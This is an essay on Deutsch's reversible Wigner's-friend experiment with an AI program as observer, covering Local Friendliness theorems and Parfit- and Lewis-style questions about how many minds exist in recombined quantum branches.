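Aaronson likes to tell a story he heard from the physicist John Preskill. In the far future, engineers have built a quantum computer that can pass for a human in conversation. To make sure it really is a quantum computer, they ask it to factor a 10,000-digit number with Shor's algorithm, which relies on interference. After it succeeds, they ask whether it felt itself branch into many copies that later came back together or stayed a single consciousness, and whether it can tell from introspection which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. The computer replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

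The joke is technically correct. If the computer's mind took part in the factoring and had a different thought in each component, it had to uncompute every memory of those thoughts. Otherwise the components could not have interfered, and the factoring would have failed.

A memory that is the same in every component does not destroy interference. In 1985, David Deutsch used this fact to design an experiment in which an observer loses all trace of what she saw but leaves a record that she saw something definite.

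### The note and the reversal

Deutsch's friend measures the spin of an atom. Cavalcanti (2020), in *The view from a Wigner bubble*, divides the friend into a "sensory organ", which takes in the result, and an "introspective organ", which checks only that the sensory organ has finished observing. Cavalcanti finds it unclear whether the introspective organ is still part of the friend after the reversal, and suggests treating it as an external system. Nurgalieva and Renner (2021), in *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments*, instead give the friend a notebook, which she sends out of her laboratory.

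If the friend is a mind-program, the note can be a single extra qubit. Call its two states "blank" and "definite", where "definite" stands for the message "I saw one definite result." The experiment has five steps:

1. The operator prepares the qubit in the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The program is ready and the note is empty: |+⟩|R⟩|blank⟩.
2. The program reads the qubit: (|0⟩|M0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2 · |blank⟩.
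3. It writes the note: (|0⟩|M0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2 · |definite⟩.
4. The operator takes the note away and uncomputes everything else: |+⟩|R⟩|definite⟩.
5. She measures the qubit in the +/− basis and gets + every time.

If the state collapses in step 2, the machine continues in either |0⟩|M0⟩ or |1⟩|M1⟩, and step 4 leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩. Each is an equal superposition of |+⟩ and |−⟩, so the operator gets + only half the time.

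Wigner's original experiment offers no such test, because Wigner only asks his friend what she saw. When Violaris draws it as a circuit, she can put the irreversible measurement at either the friend's reading or Wigner's question. Both circuits give 0 half the time and 1 half the time. *An analysis of Wigner's friend in the framework of quantum mechanics* (2025) points out that Deutsch changed the experiment by having the outside experimenter measure the friend and the qubit together. The plus sign between the two components belongs to the joint state of the friend and the qubit, so no measurement on the friend alone can reveal it.

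One + proves little, since collapse would produce it half the time. Twenty in a row would happen by chance about once in a million attempts. But the test is lopsided, because a faulty machine can imitate collapse. Andrew Steane, who argued that a quantum computer needs only one universe, makes this explicit by writing an angle α into the superposition. In the notation used here, Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, would have step 2 produce

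(|0⟩|M0⟩ + e^(iα)|1⟩|M1⟩)/√2

The chance of a + is then (1 + cos α)/2. If stray fields make α vary at random from run to run, the operator gets + half the time even without a collapse. A long series of + results is therefore good evidence against a collapse inside the machine. Mixed results could come from either a collapse or poor engineering.

### Why the note must not reveal the result

If the program wrote "I saw 0" or "I saw 1", the operator would have this state after the reversal:

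(|0⟩|note 0⟩ + |1⟩|note 1⟩)/√2 · |R⟩

The note is now a record of the result outside the machine, like an escaped photon. The qubit comes out + half the time, as it would after a collapse. Brukner (2018) therefore stresses, in *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts*, that the message must contain no information about which outcome the friend observed.

Even an accidental hint about the result lowers the chance of a +. If a human friend presses slightly harder with her pen after seeing a 1, so that the two possible notes have an overlap of only 0.9, the chance falls from 100 to 95 per cent. A program can avoid this by setting the same bit in both cases, but it must also take the same time in both, because a note that always arrives later after a 1 reveals the result.

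Otherwise the note can be any length. It can report that the program felt certain and spent an hour thinking about what it saw, provided that the program would have written exactly the same note after the other result.

Nurgalieva and Renner describe the remaining restriction as a dilemma. In any one run, the operator can confirm the superposition or find out what the friend observed, but apparently not both. The reversal returns the friend to its starting state, so if asked afterwards, it would probably answer that it had not begun the measurement yet.

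### What a series of + results would rule out

According to *Relative Facts of Relational Quantum Mechanics are Incompatible with Quantum Mechanics* (2022), Deutsch wanted to show that an experiment could in principle distinguish the Copenhagen interpretation from many worlds. Whether an experiment can do this depends on the version of the Copenhagen interpretation. Nurgalieva and Renner distinguish an older version, in which everyone must draw the line between the quantum and classical parts of the world in the same place, from a newer one, in which each observer draws her own line.

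On the older version, only something on the classical side can be an observer. If the friend is on that side, the operator's final measurement makes no sense, because it requires superpositions of the friend's states. If the friend is on the quantum side, the operator always gets +, but the friend's note is meaningless because the friend was never an observer. On the newer version, as in QBism and relational quantum mechanics, the friend is right from its own point of view and the operator still always gets +. Pilot-wave theory predicts the same results, and the particles are in only one of the two components when the friend writes its note. On the many-worlds interpretation, the friend writes a true note in each component.

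Cavalcanti concludes that the experiment could show that the friend's measurement caused no objective collapse, but wouldn't favour many worlds over other no-collapse theories. This seems right, though even the evidence against collapse would be limited. GRW predicts few jumps when little matter moves, so a GRW theorist could also expect + almost every time from a program running on qubits.

The experiment is a much better test of Wigner's 1961 proposal that a conscious observation makes the state collapse. Cavalcanti points out that this proposal is a rival theory to quantum mechanics, with different predictions, and not an interpretation of it. If the program is conscious, a series of + results refutes the proposal. A defender could reply that the results show only that the program was not conscious. Wigner later gave up the special role of consciousness and came to think that quantum theory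 fails for large objects in general.

### What the note proves

Deutsch drew a stronger conclusion. The final + shows that both components were still there when the reversal began. The note shows that the friend saw something definite in each. Between steps 2 and 4, therefore, there were two observers with different experiences, in what Deutsch called parallel universes. (Whether they were separate minds, and what became of them, needs an argument of its own.)

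The note supports this argument less than it seems to. The program writes "definite" whenever it reads a |0⟩ or a |1⟩. By linearity, it must also write "definite" when it reads a |+⟩, whatever the experience is like and however many subjects have it.

Brukner excludes a program that first checks whether it is in a superposition and, if so, writes "I have not observed a definite outcome", because this conflicts with what we mean by a measurement and would break a known limit on how well anyone can tell quantum states apart. If the program always wrote "definite" after reading a |0⟩ and "not definite" after reading a |+⟩, its note would distinguish these two states without error. No measurement can do that, because the states are not orthogonal. So the kind of introspection that the engineers in Preskill's story hoped for is physically impossible, even while the memory is intact.

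The note is still evidence that the reading took place. Cavalcanti treats it only as that, and observes that the test for collapse works equally well without it. But a one-qubit memory, connected to a second qubit that records whether the memory is full, could produce the same note. Our reason for thinking that anyone had an experience is the assumption that the program is conscious. Someone who accepts functionalism and a real, uncollapsed state, and counts a mind in every working component of that state, would already count two observers before the program wrote anything.

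Cavalcanti mainly objects to the assumption that the quantum state is real. A QBist rejects this assumption and won't infer two universes. She can still learn from the note that if she had examined the friend's sensory organ after the reading, she would not have found it in the ready state. But the claim that the friend saw 0 in one world and 1 in another is true or false only within a theory that gives it a meaning, such as Everett's.

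He illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between a physicist called Eugene and his friend Franz, a convinced QBist who is an artificial intelligence on a quantum computer. Before the experiment, Franz is willing to bet on what he will see, but points out that he could only collect his winnings inside the laboratory. Afterwards he doesn't remember the runs that Eugene reversed, but he supposes that he wouldn't have sent the message if he hadn't meant it. Franz is in the same position as Preskill's computer, except that he has the message as evidence, and he trusts it for much the same reasons as anyone else would.

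Franz and Eugene agree that there was an experience inside the laboratory. Franz adds only that a result can be definite from the inside without being definite for Eugene. The QBist therefore accepts that there was experience in the machine, but leaves open how many experiences an outsider should count.

### Predictions from an observation that will be erased

The program could also add a prediction to its note. Without collapse, the operator always gets +, so a program that knows the plan should predict + with certainty, even while its memory contains a 0. If it instead reasoned from reading a 0 that the qubit is now |0⟩, it might wrongly predict + with a probability of one half. It would make this same prediction after reading a 1, so writing it down wouldn't reveal the result.

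Steane's 2026 paper explains what went wrong. If someone may later erase an observer's observation, the observer can't reason as though the result were simply a fact from then on. She has to add a condition such as "as long as nobody undoes what I have observed".

His main example is a puzzle that Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published in 2018. Program A reads a quantum coin whose weights are 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. After heads it sends program B a qubit in the state |0⟩, and after tails it sends one in the state |+⟩. Program B then reads this qubit. Leaving out everything but the readings, the state of the two closed machines is

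(|heads, 0⟩ + |tails, 0⟩ + |tails, 1⟩)/√3

An operator now measures machine A as a whole in a plus/minus basis, here the sum and difference of its "heads" and "tails" states. A second operator does the same to machine B. The probability that both get "minus" is 1/12, but three inferences seem to rule this out:

- If machine A gives "minus", program B must have read 1.
- If program B read 1, program A must have read tails, because after heads B always reads 0.
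- If program A read tails, it sent |+⟩, so machine B must give "plus".

Steane rejects the inference from tails to "plus" because the measurement on machine A comes before the one on machine B and mixes the "heads" and "tails" components. The inference would be correct if A's record of having read tails survived until the measurement on machine B. Program A should therefore have concluded only that machine B will give "plus" if nobody disturbs A's record, and this conclusion leads to no contradiction.

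This is a sensible rule for making predictions, and it doesn't depend on how many observers there are. Steane argues that it applies on both single-world and many-worlds views. He also warns against relying on what thinking quantum computers tell us to settle the dispute, because their behaviour "will depend on how they are programmed". If their designers train them instead, they will favour whatever reasoning best meets the designers' goals. In the example above, one program writes "one half" and another writes "certain" because they were programmed differently, so their notes don't show how many minds there are.

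People's reports of their experiences are useful evidence, even though evolution and upbringing helped shape them, because they usually change when the experiences do. Linearity prevents the program's report from changing in this way, as it does with the word "definite" in the note.

Steane also proposes reserving the word "observation" for results that nothing can erase. On this definition, the program in Deutsch's experiment never observes anything. Its reading is only "measurement-like", so a believer in a single world can expect + every time without worrying about a second observer. Steane objects that Deutsch assumed the point in dispute, that a fully reversible machine has everything that matters for an observation.

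His definition has the odd consequence that whether something was an observation at noon can depend on what happens at midnight. Steane accepts this and compares it to the horizon of a black hole, whose exact position depends on what falls in later. The definition is a reasonable way to track which results people can safely reason from, but it doesn't settle whether a reversible program has experiences. Steane says his position doesn't require a view on how consciousness relates to reversibility.

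### Can there have been one observer with one unknown result?

The most natural reading of the note is that the friend saw 0 or saw 1, and the operator doesn't know which. There would then be one observer with one experience. Deutsch's experiment doesn't rule this out, but the Local Friendliness theorem of Bong and colleagues shows how much else one would have to give up to keep this reading. Cavalcanti, one of Bong's coauthors, notes that a version with one friend is enough to show this.

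Prepare two qubits in the state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. The program reads one of them, and a distant physicist called Bob has the other. In each run, the operator chooses at random between two actions. She either asks the program what it read and takes the answer as her own result, or uncomputes the reading and measures the qubit in the +/− basis. Bob chooses between two measurements, B1 and B2. Score every result as +1 or −1, multiply the operator's result by Bob's, and let E be the average of this product for a given pair of choices. Now combine the four averages:

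S = E(ask, B1) + E(ask, B2) + E(reverse, B1) − E(reverse, B2)

For the best choice of B1 and B2, quantum mechanics predicts S = 2√2, or about 2.83.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Absoluteness of observed events:** in every run the program's reading is a single fact, c, even if the operator later erases it.
- **No superdeterminism:** c is not correlated with the choices that the operator and Bob make afterwards.
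- **Locality:** neither person's choice changes the probabilities of the other's results, even for a given value of c.

For the runs with a given value of c, let b₁ and b₂ be Bob's average results for B1 and B2. By locality, these averages don't depend on what the operator does. When she asks, her result is c, so the first two terms of S add up to c(b₁ + b₂), which is at most |b₁ + b₂|.

Let a be her average result when she reverses the reading. Because every result is +1 or −1, E(reverse, B1) is at most 1 − |a − b₁|, and −E(reverse, B2) is at most 1 − |a + b₂|. Since |a − b₁| and |a + b₂| add up to at least |b₁ + b₂|, these two terms add up to at most 2 − |b₁ + b₂|. Adding all four terms gives S ≤ 2. The same limit holds for the other value of c. Since c doesn't depend on anyone's choices, the limit also holds for all the runs together.

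Bell's theorem gives the same limit for ordinary pairs of particles, but from stronger assumptions. In an ordinary Bell test, a physicist who measures a qubit in the +/− basis can say there is no fact about whether she would have found 0 or 1, since nobody measured that. Here the program measures it in every run. If S exceeds 2 and the program counts as an observer, one of the three assumptions is false. Pilot-wave theory rejects locality and can keep a single result. Many worlds and QBism reject the absoluteness of observed events.

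### QUALL-E and the assumptions about thoughts

All of this depends on whether the friend is an observer at all. Wiseman and colleagues designed their version of the theorem for QUALL-E, their imagined human-level AI, which they thought people could broadly accept as one. They replaced the assumptions about observed events with four others, which can be put roughly as follows:

- **Local Agency:** a free choice is correlated only with relevant events in its future light cone. This does the work of both locality and no superdeterminism.
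- **Physical Supervenience:** a thought depends on physical processes in some limited region of space and time.
- **Ego Absolutism:** my own thoughts, if I can communicate them, are real absolutely and not just relative to something.
- **Friendliness:** if another party shows at least my level of cognitive ability, it has thoughts that are as real as mine.

If QUALL-E thinks "I read 0", the last three assumptions make this thought an absolute fact about what happened in a particular place at a particular time. The thought can then replace c in the argument above, so S again cannot exceed 2. The theorem also needs two assumptions about technology, namely human-level AI and a large, fast universal quantum computer. It does not assume that quantum mechanics applies to everything.

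If the experiment gave a value above 2, something would have to go. Wiseman and colleagues argue that this would rule out the popular attitude that quantum theory needs no interpretation, because people who hold it don't question any of the assumptions. The other views have ways out, but they imply different numbers of subjects:

| Assumption rejected | A view that rejects it | Subjects in the machine after the reading |
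|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | Pilot-wave theory, if only particles can have minds | One |
| Physical Supervenience | Albert and Loewer's many minds | Infinitely many |
| Ego Absolutism | Many worlds, with a mind in each working component | Two |
| Friendliness | Reversible machines cannot think | None |

Even a perfect experiment with QUALL-E would therefore not settle how many subjects there are. The derivation also relies on each run having a single thought to serve as c. Kent replies that the assumptions leave the number of friends open. If the machine contained two friends, there would be two thoughts and no single c.

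### Photons, processors and a machine that could think

Experimenters have already found violations using very simple systems as the friend. In 2019 Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues used six photons to test a closely related inequality derived by Brukner, and exceeded its limit by five standard deviations. In the experiment of Bong and colleagues, the path of a photon served as the friend.

Quantum processors allow larger friends. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* rates a friend by its "branch factor", which measures how much harder it is to make the friend's two components interfere than to tell them apart. A single photon scores 0, and the largest friend that produced a violation scored 16. The agents that Laux and Cavalcanti ran on IBM hardware differed in kind because they used their measurement results to make a decision.

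None of these friends is a plausible mind. The path of a photon holds one bit, and nothing in the photon uses it. A larger register that repeats the same bit many times is a more robust record, but it doesn't process what it records. Even the agents on the IBM processor run for only a short series of gates. Cavalcanti remarks that such systems may be enough for relational quantum mechanics, but for QBism he would want a friend that can use quantum theory to place bets. A functionalist counting subjects needs more than that, since the friend would have to run a program that would be conscious on an ordinary computer.

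We almost certainly could not do the experiment with a human friend. Steane calculates that if a four-kilogram cat were kept in a superposition of two places ten centimetres apart for one second, a change in gravity of about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared would be enough to flip the sign between the two parts of the superposition from + to −. The gas around the cat is far more sensitive. Moving one hydrogen atom by a nanometre on the other side of the Milky Way would alter the paths of the gas molecules within about ten nanoseconds. Steane objects to calling such problems "technical difficulties", because nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow a solution. If the observer is a program, the states that record its two readings can differ by far less moving matter.

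The computer would still have to be enormous. The estimate quoted earlier for a human-level program was about 10¹⁹ logical qubits and 10¹⁴ sequential operations. The same number of ordinary bits would fill more than a million one-terabyte drives. If any qubit could fail at any step, there would be about 10³³ chances for a fault, and error correction would have to handle nearly all the faults that occurred without letting the result leak out.

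Speed is a problem too. At one operation per microsecond, 10¹⁴ operations in a row take about three years, and reversing them takes about as long again. Deutsch's experiment would have to be run twenty times before collapse had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the results expected without it, and those runs would take about 127 years. At one operation per nanosecond, the twenty runs would take about six and a half weeks.

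## Whether recombined branches were separate minds

Suppose the program in the reversed machine reads its qubit at noon and thinks about the result until one o'clock. The operator then runs everything backwards for an hour, and at two the program is ready to read the qubit again and remembers nothing. If the program is conscious at all, there was one subject just before noon and there is one again after two. How many were there at half past twelve?

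Strictly speaking, these were components of the quantum state, not branches, because no information leaked out of the machine. Even so, a functionalist who believes in many worlds and divides the state in the computational basis has good reasons to count two subjects. The reversal then replaces both versions with a single program with no trace of either. People disagree about whether this should change how many subjects we count as existing at half past twelve.

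### Two subjects who ceased or fused

The best argument for counting two subjects is that the reversed machine is still in the same state as a closed one at half past twelve. Nothing the operator does after one o'clock can change how many subjects the machine contains at half past twelve.

This argument doesn't tell us what became of the two. In most stories about fusion, two people turn into one person who remembers both lives, but no quantum computer can fuse minds like that. Suppose each version of the program spends the hour inventing a word that the operator doesn't know, and compare two cases. In both, the version that read 0 invents "apple". The version that read 1 invents "river" in one case and "stone" in the other. The two quantum states agree in one of their two equally weighted components, so their overlap is ½. But a mind that remembered "apple" and "river" would be perfectly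 distinguishable from one that remembered "apple" and "stone", which means an overlap of 0. Unitary evolution never changes an overlap, so no sequence of gates can reliably turn the two versions into one mind that remembers both words. (The operator could run the program again on each reading and store both words, but those memories would come from the new runs.)

So the two versions "fuse" only in the sense that both end up as the same ready program. It seems more accurate to say that they cease. They do so gradually, because the reversal removes the latest thoughts first and the reading last. Just before two o'clock the two programs differ by a single bit, and one gate removes that difference.

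### One subject throughout

Someone who thinks of a subject as a lasting physical thing might say that there was only one subject, a program that had an unusual hour and then forgot it. The same chip ran the whole time, with one program at the start and one at the end, and the final interference depends on both components together. Steane's reasons for treating a quantum computation as a single process also support this view. If there was only one subject, there is no need to explain where a second came from or where it went.

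The view that there was only one subject has trouble explaining what that subject was experiencing at half past twelve. It can't have been only a 0 or only a 1, because nothing favors one component over the other. It can't have been both in any ordinary sense either, because neither version of the program could remember or mention what the other had read. The fact that there was only one chip gives the view little support, because the open machine also has only one chip, and a believer in many worlds who accepts Wallace's argument counts two subjects there.

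### No fact about the number

Derek Parfit thought some questions about persons have no hidden answer. If someone divided into two people, each with all his memories and character, he could not be identical to both, because they are not identical to each other, and there would be no reason to say he was one rather than the other. Parfit (1993), in *The indeterminacy of identity*, calls such questions "empty" because we already know everything that happened and only have to choose the most convenient description.

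The same might be true of the machine. We know its amplitudes, its gates and the contents of both memories. Perhaps "two minds" and "one mind in two conditions" are just two descriptions of these facts.

But Parfit was asking whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another, whereas we are asking about a single time. Suppose the version that read 1 was in pain at half past twelve and the other was not. Whether anyone was in pain doesn't seem to depend on which description is more convenient. Parfit's argument works much better for whether either version survived until two o'clock. It may also apply to the last steps of the reversal, when the two versions are almost the same and a functionalist can accept that it is vague how many there are.

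### A subject relative to each component

The remaining answer is that there was a subject who had read a definite number, but only relative to a component or a point of view inside the machine. Cavalcanti gave Christopher Fuchs an argument for something like this in Vienna in 2007. It has three premises: a quantum state expresses one's own degrees of belief, no hidden facts could make those beliefs more specific, and no observer is more central to the universe than any other. Given the first two, the operator cannot treat the friend's result as a fact before she opens the laboratory. Given the third, she must accept that the friend saw something definite. Cavalcanti concluded that events exist relative to observers. If the operator reverses the laboratory, the friend's observation is "forever outside any causal relation" with her, and even with the restored friend.

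*A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts* suggests something similar, and explains that the facts in question can be observers' immediate experiences. A believer in many worlds can make the related claim that, relative to the component in which the program read 0, there is one program and it read 0. The same goes for the component in which it read 1.

The total is hard to settle because a count within either component gives only one subject. If both components are real, it seems natural to add the two counts and get two subjects. But if facts relative to different observers can't be added, there is no total number of subjects.

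*Relative Facts of Relational Quantum Mechanics are Incompatible with Quantum Mechanics* argues that relative facts are in worse trouble than this. In its example, the friend measures three entangled qubits, and the operator then measures each qubit together with the friend's record of it. Score all six results as +1 or −1. Arguments of this type rely on two kinds of perfect correlation:

- The operator's three results multiply to +1.
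- Any one of her results, multiplied by the friend's results for the other two qubits, gives −1.

When the second rule's three cases are multiplied together, each of the friend's results appears twice and cancels out, leaving the operator's three results with a product of −1. This contradicts the first rule, so the six results can't all have values that fit the predictions.

A defender of relative facts can reasonably reply that the six results never belong on one list, because the operator's measurement disturbs the friend's records. The argument also explicitly exempts QBism. But a defender who won't list two observers' results together has no obvious way to list the observers together and count them.

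### Is a reversed thought thought twice?

Counting the subjects at half past twelve also raises the question of what happens between one and two, when the operator reverses the hour of thinking (U) by applying U⁻¹. Aaronson asks whether a simulated brain has the same thoughts and feelings again during U⁻¹, and whether the second experience would differ because it is reversed in time. Perhaps there are no experiences at all, since U followed by U⁻¹ is just a complicated way of doing nothing.

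Doing nothing is only the overall effect. Someone who takes the train to Edinburgh and back ends up where she started, but she has still been to Edinburgh. In the two-question procedure, a gate between the forward run and the backward run gives the whole sequence an effect, yet the forward run is exactly the same without that gate. If thoughts required the whole sequence to have an effect, a gate at one o'clock would determine whether anyone had been thinking since noon. (If an engineer noticed that the two runs cancel and deleted both of them from the circuit, there really would be no thoughts, because nothing would run.)

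Reversing the computation takes the machine through all the same states again, in the opposite order. The reversal can even use the same gates, because controlled-NOT and Toffoli gates are their own inverses. If experience depended only on which states occur, every thought would happen twice.

The second time would not feel backwards, because when the machine returns to its state at half past twelve, its memory contains only what happened between noon and then. If anyone is having an experience at that moment, time seems to them to have been passing normally.

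Most functionalists have a reason to say "once", because they care about what each state leads to. A surprise might lead to a decision in the forward run, but in the backward run the decision comes first, and the gates erase it before they restore the surprise. Suppose someone changes a bit halfway through to tell the program that it misread the qubit. This affects what the program thinks next in the forward run. In the backward run, the gates instead compute different earlier states that would have led to the altered one, which does not resemble a mind responding to new information.

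This reasoning assumes that causation has a direction inside a machine whose every step is reversible. A functionalist who requires only the right correlations between states need not accept that, and so could still say "twice". That answer would give four episodes of thinking instead of two, but the same number of subjects at half past twelve. Aaronson explores the idea that a system must take part in irreversible processes to be conscious.

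### Fission, fusion and forgetting

Parfit's account of division helps describe what happened to the two versions. He replaces the question "Is it the same person?" with questions about two relations, psychological connectedness and continuity. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* define connectedness as having overlapping memories, and continuity as being linked by a chain of such overlaps. The notes also list fusion, and people who both divide and join, among his cases.

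In the reversed machine, each version is strongly connected to the program that was ready at noon. The program at two o'clock remembers nothing from either version's hour, but it shares all their earlier memories and their earlier character. By Parfit's standard, if the separation lasts an hour, each version keeps nearly everything that matters. If it lasts long enough to change them, they keep much less. There is no further fact about which of them, if either, became the restored program.

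The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep the ordinary idea that survival means identity. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he describes a person as a collection of short-lived stages. The stages must all be mentally linked to one another, and the person includes every stage that can be added without breaking this rule. On this view, when someone divides, there are two such collections, so there were two people all along. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares the two people to roads that share a stretch before they fork.

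On Lewis's theory, the two people share one set of experiences before the division. Lewis says that their shared stage "does the thinking for both". Parfit explains that Lewis counts people before a division as one if they have been identical up to that time. We can then speak of "one person" who is going to divide, although Lewis's theory holds that this person is really two. On this theory, there can therefore be more people than subjects at a given moment.

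Lewis's rule gives two different results for the reversed machine, depending on how much the program forgets:

- If losing an hour is like ordinary forgetting, the restored program is still linked to both versions. There are then two people, who share their stages before noon and after two o'clock, like roads that separate around a lake and meet again.
- If the separation is so long that the restored program is no longer linked to either version, there are three people. One reads 0 and ends with the reversal, another reads 1 and ends with the reversal, and the third misses the whole period and continues afterwards. All three share the stages before noon.

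Lewis discusses a case very like the second, from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*. An insurance scheme records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis says the division happens when the scheme makes the recording. One person dies in the accident, and the other continues after a gap. He thinks the two can share only a plural wish to survive, and that the scheme satisfies "let at least one of us survive" but not "let all of us survive". The same would be true of a mind-program that learned at noon that it faced a long separation and a reset.

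Mental links come in degrees, so no exact length of time separates the two-person case from the three-person case. But in either case, two stages are thinking at half past twelve. Whether we count two people or three depends on how we choose to join stages into lives.

Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, use Lewis's idea of overlapping people to allow for uncertainty in many worlds. They propose interpreting what people say before a measurement so that the speakers "cannot say in advance which branch or world is theirs". A person can then wonder what she will see, even if she knows that every result will occur. Tappenden (2010), in *Varieties of Divergence*, argues that overlapping people can't produce this uncertainty, and that Saunders and Wallace don't actually want overlapping people.

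Whoever is right, the proposal fits the open machine better than the reversed one. In the open machine, each branch has its own continuing history after decoherence, so "my branch" can refer to one of them. In the reversed machine, the two histories last two hours at most. The program can still ask at noon which reading will be "mine", but after two o'clock nothing distinguishes the person who had one reading from the person who had the other.

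*All the worlds a stage* contrasts Lewis's theory with the alternative that a person is a single stage. On this view we can ignore how the stages join up and count the two that exist at half past twelve.

Ordinary amnesia also supports the view that the number of minds at a given time doesn't depend on what happens later. A patient under light sedation may talk to the surgeon and afterwards remember nothing, but we don't conclude that the patient wasn't awake during the operation. The restored program's lack of memory is no better evidence that nobody was thinking at half past twelve.

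We are confident about the patient partly because the surgeon heard her speak, so we don't have to rely on her memory alone. Nobody outside the program can know what it read if the reversal is to work, though a note that it read something can survive, as in Deutsch's experiment. The program's forgotten hour also includes two streams of experience that nobody ever had together, whereas the patient had only one.

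*Asymmetric personal identity* describes a man called Mitty who fights crime at night and remembers his dull suburban days, but who remembers nothing of his nights during the day. The paper concludes that the nighttime Mitty was the daytime Mitty, but that the daytime Mitty will not be the nighttime one. If memory determines identity in this one-sided way, each version of the program was the ready program at noon, but the restored program was never either version.

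### If the components stay apart for a year

An hour is easy to dismiss, so suppose the two versions live separately for a year of their own time, perhaps in simulated surroundings where one learns Portuguese and the other takes up the cello. The operator then reverses everything, which takes another year if she runs the gates at the same speed. Can the reversal make it false that two subjects existed in, say, the previous June?

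Under Steane's definition of an observation, whether an earlier reading counts as an observation depends on later events. A similar rule for experiences would mean that the Portuguese lessons take place in June, but whether anyone experiences them depends on what an operator does months later. This is not physically contradictory, since nobody could find out the number of subjects in June and use it to predict the operator's choice. But functionalists have little reason to accept such a rule, because the pattern of causes and effects in June is already complete before the operator acts.

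The many-worlds interpretation raises a further problem for the rule. Suppose the operator measures a qubit at the end of the year to decide what to do. In one branch she opens the machine and meets someone who remembers the whole year, and in the other she reverses it. Both branches have the same past, including June. If opening the machine means that there were two subjects in June and reversing it means that there weren't, the same June has two different numbers of subjects. A supporter of the rule would have to say that the number of past subjects is relative to the branch in which someone asks.

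On Lewis's theory, how many people share the program's stages at noon also depends on what happens to the program later, just as the number of roads sharing a stretch of tarmac depends on what happens at the next junction. This is harmless, because later events don't change the number of stages thinking then.

The length of the separation affects the number of subjects only when it is very short. If the components differ for less time than any thought takes, neither has a thought of its own, and there is no good reason to count a second subject. Once each component has had time for an experience that the other lacks, a longer separation changes what the reversal destroys, but not how many subjects there were.

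### When a memory cancels out

In the examples so far, the operator finishes by restoring the ready program. She could also mix the two versions so that a memory of the reading remains. After the program has read the qubit, let her apply an operation that treats |0⟩|M0⟩ and |1⟩|M1⟩ just as a Hadamard gate treats |0⟩ and |1⟩:

|0⟩|M0⟩ → (|0⟩|M0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2
|1⟩|M1⟩ → (|0⟩|M0⟩ − |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2

If the machine starts in an equal superposition of |0⟩|M0⟩ and |1⟩|M1⟩, the amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2 for |1⟩|M1⟩ cancel, as they did for |1⟩ in the two-Hadamard experiment, and only |0⟩|M0⟩ remains. Before the operation, one version of the program remembered a 0 and the other a 1. Afterwards there is only one version, which is certain to remember a 0.

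The operator can carry out the operation by uncomputing the reading, applying an ordinary Hadamard gate to the qubit and running the program again. The Hadamard gate turns the restored qubit into |0⟩, so the two contributions to |1⟩ cancel before the second run begins. During that run, the machine's state never contains a program reading a 1, so it is wrong to describe the cancellation as two subjects who were about to remember a 1 erasing each other.

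We should add the amplitudes before looking for minds in the resulting state. If we write the calculation as a sum over paths, we can follow both cancelling contributions through an hour of thought, but neither is a component of the machine's state, and neither contains a subject. Similarly, entries of plus one and minus one pound in a bank's books do not mean that the bank holds two pounds. Vaidman's computer that seemed to be squaring both 5 and 10 illustrates the same point.

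The state did contain both versions before the mixing, so a functionalist who counts subjects in coherent components should say that both existed. Either version alone would have led to two successors, one remembering a 0 and the other a 1, but together they lead to only one. When the components mix, their amplitudes add but their numbers of subjects do not, so the linearity argument for counting a mind in each component works only while the components stay separate.

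If the cancellation is slightly imperfect, with amplitudes of +0.50 and −0.49, a component with a weight of 0.0001 remains. It contains a complete program that remembers a 1. If we simply count components, it is a second subject, however small its weight.

### Does the friend's memory persist?

The survivor remembers a 0. Is she the version that read 0 earlier, with her memory intact, or the version that read 1, with her memory changed? Both contributed equally to her amplitude. Allard Guérin, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A no-go theorem for the persistent reality of Wigner's friend's perception*, show that even assigning a probability to each possibility leads to trouble. They make three assumptions:

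- **Joint probability:** what the friend perceives before and after the operator's action has a joint probability, which agrees with the separate probabilities for each time.
- **No collapse:** the Born rule gives those separate probabilities, applied to a state that never collapses.
- **Linearity:** if someone chooses the qubit's starting state at random, the joint probability is the corresponding average, and it depends on nothing except the resulting mixed state.

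Their proof uses a measurement by the operator, but they note that an operation like the one above is enough. The contradiction then follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the friend's memory contains a 0 both before and after the operation.

1. If the qubit starts in |0⟩, the memory is certainly 0 at first and is 0 half the time afterwards, so p = 1/2.
2. If it starts in |1⟩, the memory is never 0 at first, so p = 0.
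3. If it starts in |+⟩, the memory is 0 half the time at first and always 0 afterwards, so p = 1/2.

A fair coin toss between |0⟩ and |1⟩ therefore gives an average p of 1/4. A fourth starting state has amplitudes of about −0.38 for |0⟩ and 0.92 for |1⟩. If someone prepares this state 41.4 per cent of the time, and |0⟩ and |+⟩ 29.3 per cent of the time each, no measurement can distinguish the resulting mixture from the coin toss. By linearity, the average p must again be 1/4. But |0⟩ and |+⟩ together contribute 0.293 to that average, so p for the fourth state would have to be about −0.10. Probabilities cannot be negative, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

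Allard Guérin and colleagues link each assumption to an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which it fails. In many worlds, as they understand it, the joint probability does not exist, because without decoherence there is no way to match the observer's versions at one time with those at another. They quote the physicist John Bell's remark about Everett that we have "no access to the past, but only to present memories". The second assumption fails in collapse theories, and it can also be rejected by QBists, who let the friend update her own state after seeing a result. In pilot-wave theory, the memory has a definite value at all times, so linearity must fail.

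The assumptions are compatible for some of the measurements the operator could make. If she asks what the friend saw, the friend's memory stays the same. If she measures the whole machine in its plus/minus basis, the assumptions imply that the friend's memory flips half the time, even when the machine is already in the "plus" state, which the measurement leaves unchanged. This strange result is a good reason to doubt that the assumptions describe anyone's real experience.

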